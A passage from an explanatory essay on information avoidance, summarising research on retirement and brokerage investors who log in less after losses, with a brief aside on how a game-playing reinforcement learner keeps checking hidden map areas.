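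Another commenter asked how AlphaStar, a program that plays a strategy game, had learned not to avoid checking hidden parts of the map. The example suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to discourage checking, as long as the learner also credits checking with the better decisions that follow.

### Investors who don't look

Login records suggest that people avoid bad news about their investments. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied 100,000 American retirement accounts in 2007 and 2008 and found that logins were 9.5% lower after a day on which the stock market fell. Trading doesn't explain most logins, since the average investor logged in on 85 days over the two years and traded on only two days.

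The pattern had exceptions. After falls of more than about 3%, investors logged in more often than after a day with no change, and many checked their accounts during the crash in late 2008. This fits the commenters' point about later harm, because a large loss makes the information more important. Investors who held only bonds looked more often when stocks fell, perhaps because the news made their choice look good.

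People avoid looking at bad news even when they already know it. In *Attention Utility*, Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) examined accounts at a British broker in the days after an investor bought a stock. If the stock had risen the day before, the investor was 3.7 percentage points more likely to log in. The difference was 1.5 points after the team controlled for the market and the investor's other holdings. Investors who had logged in on a Saturday were also more likely to log in again on Sunday if the stock had risen on Friday, although the market was closed and prices had not changed since their last login.

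In later experiments, the team told investors how one of their stocks had done and offered to pay them to answer questions about it. Investors were about 21% more likely to take part if the stock had gained. Doubling the payment had a smaller effect than a gain, and promising new information about the stock made little difference.

These results are strong evidence that people avoid looking at unpleasant information, and will give up money to do so, but much weaker evidence that they learned this from earlier unpleasant experiences of looking. The investors seem to have used what they already knew to predict how looking would feel that day, which is closer to Fox's explanation. To show that demotion was responsible, researchers would need to compare people who faced the same news today but had seen different news at their last login.

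The results also don't show that reward distorts beliefs. Most investors who stayed away after a loss already knew about it, so they were avoiding the sight of it rather than denying that it had happened.

Avoidance is not always a mistake. Investors who checked their accounts less often in falling markets also traded less, and Sicherman and colleagues suggest that this may have kept some from selling at a bad time. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that a loss on one stock also reduced trading in an investor's other stocks, almost entirely because the investor logged in less. Logging in less could prevent a rash sale, but it could also delay a sensible one. Ignoring an unpaid tax bill is different because the debt keeps growing.
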